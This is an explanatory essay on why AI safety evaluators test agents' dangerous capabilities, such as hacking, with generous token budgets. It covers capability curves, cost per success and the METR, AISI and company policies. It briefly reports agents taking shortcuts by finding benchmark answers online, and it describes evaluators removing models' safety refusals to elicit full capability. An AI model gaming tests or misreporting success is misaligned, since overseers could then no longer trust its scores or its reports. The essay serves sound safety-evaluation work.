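# Why safety evaluators estimate what AI systems can do with a generous compute budget, and not their cost-adjusted scores

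## What a capability score measures and where cost enters

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could enable serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping someone build a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests on their own models, and so do outside bodies such as METR, a nonprofit research organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Several companies also have safety policies that require stronger protections when a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold, and they rely on evaluations to find out whether a model has reached one.

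Many of the systems under test are agents, which are language models that work on a task in steps. They run a command, read the output and then choose what to do next. An agent can keep this up for a very long time, so someone has to decide when to stop the test. That decision can change the score, because an agent that has failed by one cutoff may succeed by a later one. Safety evaluators tend to favour a late cutoff because what is expensive now may soon be cheap. Other researchers would rather report scores relative to cost, since cost determines what is practical.

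Cutoffs vary widely between evaluations. Evaluators commonly set them in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, which are often a little shorter than a word. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, a typical published budget is about 64,000 tokens per question. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, allowed 5 million.

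### How evaluators test an agent

Evaluators mostly agree on the basic vocabulary, and *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide from the AI company Anthropic, defines most of it. A task is a single problem with fixed inputs and a stated criterion of success. In a hacking test, the task might be to find a secret string of text on a machine the evaluator has set up.

A model by itself can only produce text, so the evaluator wraps it in a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and lets it act in steps. The score therefore measures the model and the scaffold together, and the scaffold can change it a lot. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that publishes tests of abstract reasoning, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with two different scaffolds. According to the results accompanying *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's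 best score was 62.7% with a minimal scaffold that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep. Its best score was 99.9% with a scaffold that preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

Inference compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, as opposed to during training. Evaluators limit it with caps on steps, tokens, time or money, the four that appear in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. A token budget caps the units of text a model may read and write in one attempt. McFadyen and colleagues count input, output and reasoning against it. An agent typically rereads the record of its earlier steps each time it takes a new one, so the same page of input can count against the budget many times.

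A large budget also helps only if the agent can use it. Models can take in a limited amount of text at once, and a long attempt exceeds that limit. McFadyen and colleagues handled this with compaction. Whenever the running record passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary and the scaffold replaced the earlier steps with it.

Because a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators repeat each task, often about five times, and average the results. They can also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task, there is a 98% chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, but only a 42% chance that all three do. Allowing k attempts is also a way to use more compute, since k full attempts cost k times as much as one.

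A person or, more often, a program then grades the result. Anthropic distinguishes what an agent reports from what it has achieved. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the grader should check the database for the reservation. Evaluators also choose whether the agent learns its grade while it is still working. McFadyen and colleagues tested both options. In one condition, the model learned whether each answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct one. In the other, it learned only that its answer had been received, and had to judge for itself whether it had solved the task.

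Evaluators use prompts, tools, fine-tuning (a round of further training) and computation to bring out what a model can do, which they call elicitation. Maximum elicitation aims to estimate the best performance that realistic effort could obtain. In practice, evaluators approach this goal but do not reach it, because there is always another scaffold or prompt that nobody has tried.

### The capability curve

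Instead of reporting performance at one budget, an evaluator can plot it against the inference compute allowed. The result is a capability curve. Drawing one does not take a fresh experiment at every budget. The evaluator runs each attempt under a large cap, notes how many tokens the successful ones had used when they succeeded, and then works out the score under any smaller cap:

score at budget *b* = (attempts that succeeded within *b* tokens) ÷ (all attempts)

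*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, treats this kind of comparison as the most credible because only the budget changes, while the model, the benchmark and the completed run stay the same. However, an agent told that its budget was small might have worked differently, so the low end of a reconstructed curve may differ slightly from the results of a real low-budget test.

A curve computed this way can only rise or stay flat, since every attempt that succeeded within 2 million tokens also succeeded within 50 million. The score at one budget is therefore a lower bound on the score of those same attempts at any larger budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the agent would very probably have scored higher with a larger budget, but the graph doesn't show how much higher. McFadyen and colleagues likewise note that a test that ends on a rising curve has measured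 only part of the performance achievable under its own rules. A failure where the curve is still rising may mean that the agent could not do the task or that it ran out of tokens.

A curve may instead reach a plateau, where more compute adds almost nothing. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model's success rate on Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises, barely improved when the token budget grew substantially. A plateau is much better evidence of a limit than a rising curve is, but only for the setup tested, because a cap on steps, a timeout or poor handling of the agent's memory can also flatten a curve. McFadyen and colleagues used budgets between ten and a thousand times the usual ones and still describe their results as a lower bound on what simple methods can elicit.

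All of this assumes that the successes are real, but some are not. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 agent attempts across nine benchmarks and searched some of the records for shortcuts. On a benchmark of web-research tasks, they found eight cases where an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. A score that includes such cases can overstate ability, so someone has to read the transcripts before the score can be treated as a lower bound.

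### An illustrative example

Suppose an agent solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens each and 30% with 50 million. AISI uses these hypothetical rates to show how changing the budget could move a model across a threshold. Suppose also that tokens cost $0.20 per million and that every attempt uses its full budget. The price is also an assumption, but at that price a 50-million-token attempt costs $10, about the average AISI reported for runs capped at 50 million tokens.

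The security company Irregular has proposed judging such results by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number that succeeded. The calculations below assume 100 tasks with one attempt at each.

| Illustrative figures | 2 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $0.40 | $10 |
| Cost of 100 attempts | $40 | $1,000 |
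| Tasks solved | 5 | 30 |
| Cost per success | $8 | about $33 |

With the large budget, the system solves six times as many tasks as with the small one, but the average cost per solved task is about four times as high. The 25 additional solved tasks cost $960, or $38.40 each, and whether that is a lot of money depends entirely on what the tasks are.

The example also assumes that, at a given budget, the agent either always solves a task or never does, so retries do not help. Without this assumption, the comparison can flip. If each small attempt instead had an independent 5% chance of solving any given task, 25 of them, which together cost the same $10 as one large attempt, would solve 1 − 0.95²⁵ of the tasks, or about 72%. The small budget would then solve more tasks at a lower cost per success, provided that someone could recognise a correct answer. Under the always-or-never assumption,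 no number of small attempts solves the extra 25 tasks, so their cost per success at the small budget is undefined. Real tasks presumably lie between these extremes.

AISI expects cost per success to start very high, when the budget is too small for almost anything to succeed, then fall as the budget grows, and then rise again as the extra tokens go to attempts that can no longer succeed. The budget with the lowest cost per success is not necessarily the one at which the agent can do the most.

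### The case for cost-adjusted scores

A cost-adjusted score is a result reported together with, or divided by, what it cost to obtain. The case for using such scores in agent testing goes back to *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024), and it starts from the fact that spending more can raise accuracy. An agent that can check its answers, for instance by running code against test cases, can keep trying. In an extreme case, the accuracy of AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, rose from close to zero to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million, without any improvement in the underlying model.

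Kapoor and colleagues ran several published agents on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. One of them, LATS, explores alternative paths while it generates code. Running on GPT-4, it solved 88.0% of the problems at a total cost of $134.50. They compared it with a deliberately crude procedure called warming, which asks GPT-4 for a solution and runs it against the example tests that come with the problem. If the tests fail, warming asks again, up to five times in all, and raises the model's randomness setting along the way. Warming solved 93.2% of the problems for $2.45, and GPT-4 on its own solved 89.6% for $1.93. LATS therefore cost over fifty times as much as warming and solved fewer problems than GPT-4 alone.

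These are old models and easy problems, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that elaborate designs may be worthwhile on harder ones. Their methodological point still holds, because a reader who compares two agents by accuracy alone, when one spent far more than the other, will credit design with gains that may have come from spending. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that researchers should control for cost even if they care only about which design is better.

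Cost matters more directly to anyone who has to pay for the agent. In the later leaderboard project, Kapoor and colleagues found that OpenAI's small model o4-mini scored 27% on a benchmark of scientific data analysis at about a fifth of the cost of GPT-5, which scored 30%. On a web-browsing benchmark, two agents scored two percentage points apart but cost $171 and $1,577 to run. A business that handles thousands of requests a day would have little use for the expensive one. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting left accuracy the same or lowered it, although that setting is not the total budget for an attempt, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now plots each system's score against its cost per task, calculated from retail token prices.

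Dollar figures are still an awkward basis for measurement. The price of OpenAI's o3 model fell by 80% after its release, so any cost-adjusted score from its first weeks was soon out of date. Cost reporting can also be inconsistent. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan (2026) re-examined 58,197 records from the same leaderboard and found that reported costs differed from standardised token-based estimates by a factor of as much as 11.7. Kapoor and colleagues had already recommended publishing token counts beside the dollar figures, so that later readers can recalculate the cost at current prices.

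They also limit their argument in a way that people who cite it against large budgets tend to overlook. They write that a buyer choosing a product needs to measure cost. For a scientific comparison of models, they would leave out dollar cost because prices tend to fall and a measurement should remain stable. They suggest controlling for the amount of computation instead.

Cost can matter to safety as well as to commerce. McFadyen and colleagues observe that the cheap end of a capability curve bears on misuse by people with few resources, while the expensive end bears on what well-funded actors could achieve. Still, a capability score at a generous budget is for someone who asks whether the system can do the task at all, if a user is willing to pay for it, while a cost-adjusted score helps someone decide whether doing it this way is worth the money at today's prices. In the example above,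 the 30% is relevant to the first person and the $8 to the second.

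## The case for testing with a generous budget

A test shows what one agent did under one set of limits on one date, but a safety evaluator has to judge what people could do with the model for as long as they have access to it. An attacker may spend more than the evaluator did, and by next year may have better software and pay much less for the same computation. The developer may no longer be able to withdraw the model. Missing a real danger would also do more harm than raising a false alarm. METR, AISI and the AI companies each state some of these premises.

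### Missed dangers and false alarms

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A false alarm leads to a delay or unnecessary safeguards. Precautions that cost *c* and would prevent a loss *L* are worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous despite a reassuring test. If they cost $100 million and would prevent a loss of $100 billion, they are worth taking when *p* is above one in a thousand. An evaluator who stops a test while the capability curve is still rising can hardly be confident that *p* is lower than that.

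METR reasons similarly in an example protocol from March 2024, which covers AI systems that could carry out harmful tasks without human help. The protocol recommends very conservative thresholds, because the evaluation is uncertain and a developer can pause to gather more evidence. When a model crosses a threshold, METR would often have the developer pause and build better tests before paying for protections against a risk that might not exist.

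Something similar happened at OpenAI in 2026. In August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the highest level of concern for hacking. After more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model had reached that level.

Precautions can be expensive, though. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. METR also didn't want its protocol to be overly conservative, since a test that flags every model as dangerous doesn't help evaluators decide which ones need precautions.

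### Richer attackers, better methods and released weights

Attackers differ in how much they can spend. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons that concerns well-resourced teams, such as a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. At the $10 assumed earlier for an attempt of 50 million tokens, $1 million would buy 100,000 attempts, far more than the handful that evaluators usually make. Anthropic's threshold for known types of weapon concerns individuals and groups with basic technical training, and for them what a system can do on a small budget matters more. OpenAI likewise wants its evaluations to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract.

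Scaffolds and elicitation techniques also keep improving after a test, which is why OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. METR similarly says of its own procedure that a month of work may fail to improve a model's performance, but general progress with agents may later make the improvement easy.

A large token budget can substitute for only some of this progress. If a future scaffold will stop an agent from repeating failed steps, giving the agent extra tokens today may show what it will later be able to do with fewer. But extra tokens may never make up for a missing tool that a future scaffold will supply.

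These improvements matter most when the developer cannot reverse the release. A company that serves a model from its own computers can watch how people use it, add safeguards or withdraw it. Once the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers set in training, anyone with a copy can keep running and modifying it. METR therefore asks developers who plan to release weights to consider what further fine-tuning might add, and OpenAI cites fine-tuning before such a release as an example of how it would adapt its tests. This argument is weaker for a hosted model, which the developer can test again when methods change.

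### What METR asks of an evaluator

In the elicitation guidelines it published alongside the protocol, METR asks for a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement. The evaluator first fine-tunes the model to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent. The scaffold must at least let the model reason in steps, use a command line and manage tasks that exceed its context limit. If the model or the scaffold has several versions, the evaluator uses the one that performs best.

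The evaluator then studies the agent's failures on a set of practice tasks. METR sorts failures by how easily somebody could fix them:

- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. An agent might submit an unchecked answer with most of its token budget left, or refuse on ethical grounds that a little fine-tuning would remove.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept.
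- **Tradeoffs** have a fix that helps on some tasks and may hurt on others. An agent might check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

In the final test, the evaluator corrects every spurious failure by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, resuming from the point of failure, or counting the attempt as a success. Real failures stand, provided that the evaluator made a good-faith effort to fix such problems on the practice tasks. The evaluator may correct tradeoffs or let them stand. METR also treats a run that ended early because of a wrongly set token limit as a spurious failure, so under its guidelines that mistake cannot count against the model.

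Because METR does not expect evaluators to find every improvement, its protocol has developers add a margin to the measured score for gains that further months of elicitation, or further training, might bring. They then compare the adjusted score with the threshold. The evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically and that they believe the margin is sufficient. Ideally, another team tries to beat their score, and someone later checks the projection against what agents achieve. When METR wrote the protocol, it had only rough estimates of how large such gains tend to be.

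The protocol is meant for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars. In its Q&A on the protocol, METR puts the cost at under $2 million per evaluation. Ten evaluations a year would cost $20 million, and METR thought that much more than this might strain the smallest frontier developers. The token budget for each task is at least twice what a person's labor on it would cost, though evaluators may spend less on the harder tasks if the model is obviously unlikely to succeed.

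For tasks where a single success is enough to do harm, such as building a biological weapon, METR suggested perhaps ten times the usual budget. The agent would be free to divide it between parallel attempts, retries and one long effort. METR's own task suite mostly left out tasks of this kind.

METR's stated target for "maximum elicitation" is therefore what *moderate* effort could reach, not a literal maximum. Its evaluators need to rule out that a known approach would predictably produce a large improvement, but not that another team would find one after trying a hundred strategies. METR's *Resources*, the overview that accompanies both documents, describes the guidelines as an attempt to balance safety against cost and warns that they may lead to underestimates or overestimates. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation under the guidelines, and it called its recommendations "somewhat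 informed and reasoned guesses".

### What the companies have committed to

OpenAI is the most specific about elicitation. It commits to testing with the highest-capability settings, the best scaffolds available at the time, and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. It also promises to watch for new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed.

However, the framework's sections on measuring capability do not specify an inference budget. Two teams could both use the best settings and scaffold but allow very different numbers of tokens or attempts. This wording may change, since Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. When OpenAI announced its finding on Astra two weeks later, it still linked to the 2025 version. It described what the model can do "with the right tools and access", which is a claim about what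 is achievable, without specifying the cost.

In the version of its policy effective from July 2026, Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations. The policy's main text sets no elicitation standard or inference budget. Anthropic writes that AI is developing too fast for the company to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

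In an October 2024 entry in its public record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including best-of-N, in which the evaluator generates several answers and keeps the best. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low and began to track such gaps. In one domain, it also had not designed its evaluations to establish the safety buffer mentioned in its earlier policy, and it explained that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. METR's margin for later improvements depends on the same kind of prediction.

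In the public summary of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), Google DeepMind commits to protocols for detecting when a model reaches a dangerous capability level at any point in its lifecycle. Repeated testing helps with methods that improve after release, but that commitment does not determine how much compute an agent may use in each test.

Some of the companies do include cost in their definitions of danger. One way a model can meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. An evaluator who recorded only the success rate could not tell whether a model had met that condition. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could lead to a new outcome, and an outcome can count as new if nobody could achieve it "for that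 cost" with earlier tools.

### How quickly an expensive capability becomes affordable

AISI's *More compute, more capability* is the clearest about falling prices. It argues that larger budgets become more accessible as the cost per token falls, so a capability that is prohibitively expensive at one time may later become affordable. It gives no price data with this argument, and estimates from other sources vary widely.

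The median estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute, is that the price per token of models that reach a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 50 each year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

The gap may arise partly because the two figures measure different things. The cost of an attempt is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, so if a model's tokens are 50 times cheaper but it needs five times as many, the task becomes only ten times cheaper. Someone planning an attack cares about the cost of the whole task.

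Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose. This can happen even as older levels of performance become cheaper, because developers can spend more to reach new ones. A new capability may therefore first appear at a price well above what an ordinary test allows.

A simple formula gives the waiting time. If a task costs *C* today and its price falls by a factor of *f* each year, it will cost *C* ÷ *f*ᵗ after *t* years. Setting this equal to an affordable budget *B* gives:

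*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) ÷ ln(*f*)

For a task that costs $10,000 today, the waiting times in years are:

| Affordable budget | Price falls 5x a year | Price falls 10x a year | Price falls 50x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| $100 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| $10 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

The disagreement over how fast prices fall has a limited effect on the wait. The highest yearly factor is ten times the lowest, but the longest wait for a $100 task is only about 2.4 times the shortest, because the formula uses the logarithm of the factor. All three rates put the task within reach of a $100 budget in under three years. If the decline slowed so much that the price only halved each year, the wait would be 6.6 years.

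The same formula can help an evaluator choose a budget. To learn what someone with $100 will be able to do in *t* years, the evaluator should test with about $100 × *f*ᵗ today. If costs fall tenfold each year, that is $1,000 for one year ahead and $10,000 for two. To look one year ahead for an attacker who could spend $1 million on a single attempt, the evaluator would have to spend $10 million on one attempt, five times METR's allowance for a whole evaluation. Evaluators can run such tests for attackers with little money, but they have to extrapolate for rich ones.

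All of this assumes that dangerous tasks become cheaper at about the same rate as benchmark questions, which is uncertain, particularly for long tasks such as breaking into a large network. The formula also requires a finite starting price, which may not exist if an agent's capability curve flattens before it can do the task.

The price may fall because the developer charges less for the same model, as OpenAI did with o3, or because a cheaper model from another company catches up. In the second case, safeguards on the model under test will not contain the capability. The result is still useful as a warning to governments and to the people who run vulnerable systems, but it is a weaker reason to restrict that particular model.

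### The objection that cost is a real barrier

Many people today can't afford an attack that costs $10,000 in computation, and a criminal who expects to earn $500 from it has no financial reason to try. This is the safety argument for cost-adjusted scores, and METR took it seriously when it set its token budget. METR conceded that a sufficiently capable agent might be concerning even if it cost far more than human labor, but argued that its limit still mostly ruled out threats that depend on agents being economically competitive with people. For instance, an agent that had to earn money to pay for its own servers would fail if its work cost more than anyone would pay for it.

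METR's other reason was that agents generally did not make good use of much larger amounts of computation. METR wrote this in 2024, when its suggested reference model was GPT-4, and later models may well behave differently.

A high price also gives defenders time to prepare. If a capability will take two years to fall in price from $10,000 to $100, software companies have that long to repair the flaws it would exploit, perhaps with help from the same models. OpenAI notes that these advances can strengthen defenses as well as attacks. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most concerning routes and give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response. These are good reasons not to treat every success at a very large budget as an emergency, and to let safeguards depend partly on price.

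These are weaker reasons for running a small test. Defenders can use the two years only if they know the capability exists, and a test capped at $100 would have recorded a failure. The price also doesn't delay an attacker who can already pay it. A risk assessment therefore needs both the level an agent can achieve and what that level costs today. An evaluator can get both from the same attempts by running the expensive test and recording the spending, but the cheap test alone gives no value of *C* to put into the formula.

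## What larger budgets revealed in the UK AI Security Institute's tests

Until late 2025, testing an agent's hacking ability with a large token budget rarely revealed much more than testing it with a small one. Agents lost track of their progress and failed to recover from mistakes, so they mostly used the extra tokens on more failed steps. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported that this had changed with the newest models.

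AISI and Irregular each tested older models and models released in November 2025 on some of their own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, a turn being one round in which the agent acts and reads the result. All the models did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones kept improving for longer and could benefit from 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allowed. Agents needed more than 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of AISI's tasks, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded those as failures.

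Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 10 million to 50 million tokens takes about 2.3 doublings. If the pattern continued, the same improvement again would require 250 million tokens.

A run cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs averaged under $1 on easy tasks and up to $20 on most hard ones, though a few tasks approached $100. Most of the expense comes from running many attempts. At AISI's average, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $5,000 per model.

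Neither organisation made enough attempts to estimate success rates precisely. AISI also could not say how much of the improvement came from the scaffold and how much from the model. But it used the same type of scaffold for the models it compared, which suggests that the newer models themselves were better at using a long attempt.

### Where success is cheapest

AISI and Irregular also calculated cost per success at different budgets on their difficult tasks. As AISI had expected, this cost fell at first and then rose. It rose because, beyond some point, doubling the budget nearly doubles the cost of every failed attempt but raises the success rate by only the usual few percentage points.

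The earlier example can show where the turn comes. Suppose an agent starts solving tasks just above 1 million tokens, and each doubling of the token budget adds five percentage points to its success rate. It then solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 28% with 50 million. As before, tokens cost $0.20 per million and every attempt uses its full budget.

| Illustrative budget | Success rate | Cost of an attempt | Cost per success |
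|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 million tokens | 1.6% | $0.25 | about $16 |
| 2 million | 5% | $0.40 | $8 |
| 2.7 million | 7% | $0.54 | about $7.50 |
| 8 million | 15% | $1.60 | about $11 |
| 50 million | 28% | $10 | about $35 |

If *b*₀ is the budget at which successes begin, *k* the gain per doubling and *p* the price per token, then:

cost per success at budget *b* = *pb* ÷ (*k* log₂(*b*/*b*₀))

This is lowest when *b* is about 2.7 times *b*₀, whatever the price and the gain per doubling.

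AISI suggests that evaluators look for this low point to avoid overspending. It is also useful for estimating what misuse would cost. Someone with many possible targets could give up on each one after 2.7 million tokens and pay about $7.50 per success, so an evaluator who reported only the $35 would make the attack look more expensive than it is. But the low point is a poor place to stop a safety test, because in this example the agent has solved only 7% of the tasks by then, a quarter of what it can solve with 50 million tokens.

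### Gains beyond hacking

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI tested whether larger budgets also help in other fields. They ran six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks. Each model made five attempts at every task with feedback on its answers and five without. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the scaffold ended the attempt if a second model judged that at least three answers in a row were effectively the same. The researchers then added AISI's existing results from two hacking benchmarks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

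For the five main benchmarks, the institute compared the score at the usual published budget with the score at its own larger budget. Where published budgets varied, it used the highest. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
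| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread in gains is almost as large as the average gain, so adding 12 points to a particular model's score would not be a reliable correction. The FrontierMath result also comes from only 12 problems, each worth more than eight points.

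Scores rose only slightly on both TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but for different reasons. On TerminalBench, the budget grew by only about a third, and scores were still climbing at a rate that would add about nine points over a tenfold increase in budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, scores barely rose even though the budget nearly doubled.

In its summer 2026 summary, AISI gave a much larger figure for the same two software benchmarks, reporting that performance rose by about 25% when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens. AISI does not specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. Either way, the main difference is that AISI started near the bottom of the usual range of budgets, while McFadyen and colleagues started at the top. TerminalBench gives each task a time limit between ten minutes and 3.3 hours, which McFadyen and colleagues convert to between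 about 1 million and 7.3 million tokens. The usual limits on SWE-Bench Pro range from 50 to 250 turns, or about half a million to 16 million tokens. An evaluator who allows 1 million tokens is missing a lot of software ability, while one who allows 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro has little more to gain from this method.

Readers often cannot tell which of these situations applies. McFadyen and colleagues compiled the test conditions from 61 publications, 42 of which did not disclose a token limit.

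HealthBench results were flat only when the tokens were spent on one long attempt. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget between ten separate attempts, the share of tasks with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. On Humanity's Last Exam, it rose from 42% to 61%. Splitting helped much less on the other three benchmarks, where an agent needs a long run to make progress. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with a split budget.

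The best division may lie between these extremes. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of how agents' solutions improve as they spend tokens, found that after an agent has summarised its context a few times, it improves no faster than it would by starting again and keeping the best result. It also reports that on one packing puzzle with 100 million tokens, three sessions beat both a single long session and ten short ones.

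### How large a budget is large enough

To decide whether a capability curve has reached a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget:

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a curve counts as flat if its result is below 1. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, the last doubling of tokens added less than 0.3 points to a flat curve. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, that allows at most one new success among 500 attempts. On the 12 FrontierMath problems, one new success among 60 attempts is enough for the curve to count as rising. A rising curve may therefore depend on very few attempts, particularly on a small benchmark.

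All ten models tested on AISI's shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, and all six tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On The Last Ones, AISI's much longer simulated attack on a corporate network, two of the five models levelled off. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 probably did so because it had reached the limit of its ability, and the company's later Mythos Preview probably because it had already completed most of the exercise.

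AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. It also hopes to predict results at large budgets from runs with smaller ones. Until that works, if a model's score is still rising as the budget grows, an evaluator can either test with a larger budget or report the score as a lower bound.

An evaluator who spends more on each attempt can afford fewer attempts. If an agent succeeds on 1% of attempts at a task, five attempts have only about a 5% chance of producing a success. A 95% chance would take about 300 attempts, which at $10 each would cost $3,000 for one task. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. AISI has released a program that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough, which saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs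 on public benchmarks. The program requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a rare success may be what a safety evaluator is looking for.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

A budget that is large enough for short tasks may be much too small for long ones. For its summer 2026 summary, AISI took 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks and found the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. It compared these numbers with how long the tasks take a skilled person, and the relation was roughly a power law:

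tokens needed ∝ (human time)ᵃ, where *a* is between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long would then need between five and ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first, while agents still get a full attempt at the short ones. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

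The exponent relating tokens to human time is uncertain. AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week of work billions. These numbers rise faster than they would with an exponent of 1, since an hour is only 60 times as long as a minute. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning, found that a tenfold increase in human time corresponded to about 15 times as many reasoning tokens. AISI's comparison also has to leave out tasks that no agent solved, and some of those may need the most tokens.

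The relation can also change with new models. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, with only 2.5 million tokens. Human time can help an evaluator choose a starting budget, but the evaluator still has to check whether the curve has flattened.

### How a cap changes the trend

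AISI tracks progress in hacking with an 80% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. At the current frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases AISI's estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Lyptus Research, a separate group, found a similar effect using a 50% horizon. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find* reports that the group's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget increased from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

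A shortage of tokens was probably not the only obstacle at the lower budget. If the number of tokens needed grows no faster than task length (an exponent of 1 or less), 20 times as many tokens should be enough for tasks at least 20 times as long, but the horizon AISI measured rose only about sevenfold.

The 14-hour estimate is also an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has timed few experts on them. In May, AISI said it could not calculate horizons for models running without the 2.5-million-token cap, because they succeeded so often. It is safer to conclude that the larger budget makes a big difference than to rely on the 14-hour figure.

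Newer models gain proportionally more from extra tokens, so a token cap lowers the measured rate of progress as well as each model's measured horizon. For models from the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which would shorten the doubling time by a little over a third.

This correction does not apply to AISI's estimate that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. AISI made that estimate in February 2026 for the period since late 2024, before it had tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 60% comes from a different period and set of models, so it cannot be used to shorten the doubling time to about three months.

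The evidence on why newer models gain more is mixed. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks on every benchmark they analysed and solved them more reliably on most, but used fewer tokens on only four of six. With extra compute, newer models improved faster than older ones in hacking, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but showed little or no such advantage elsewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, also sees no consistent trend in the gain per token, but its *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time. AISI also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, which averages hide.

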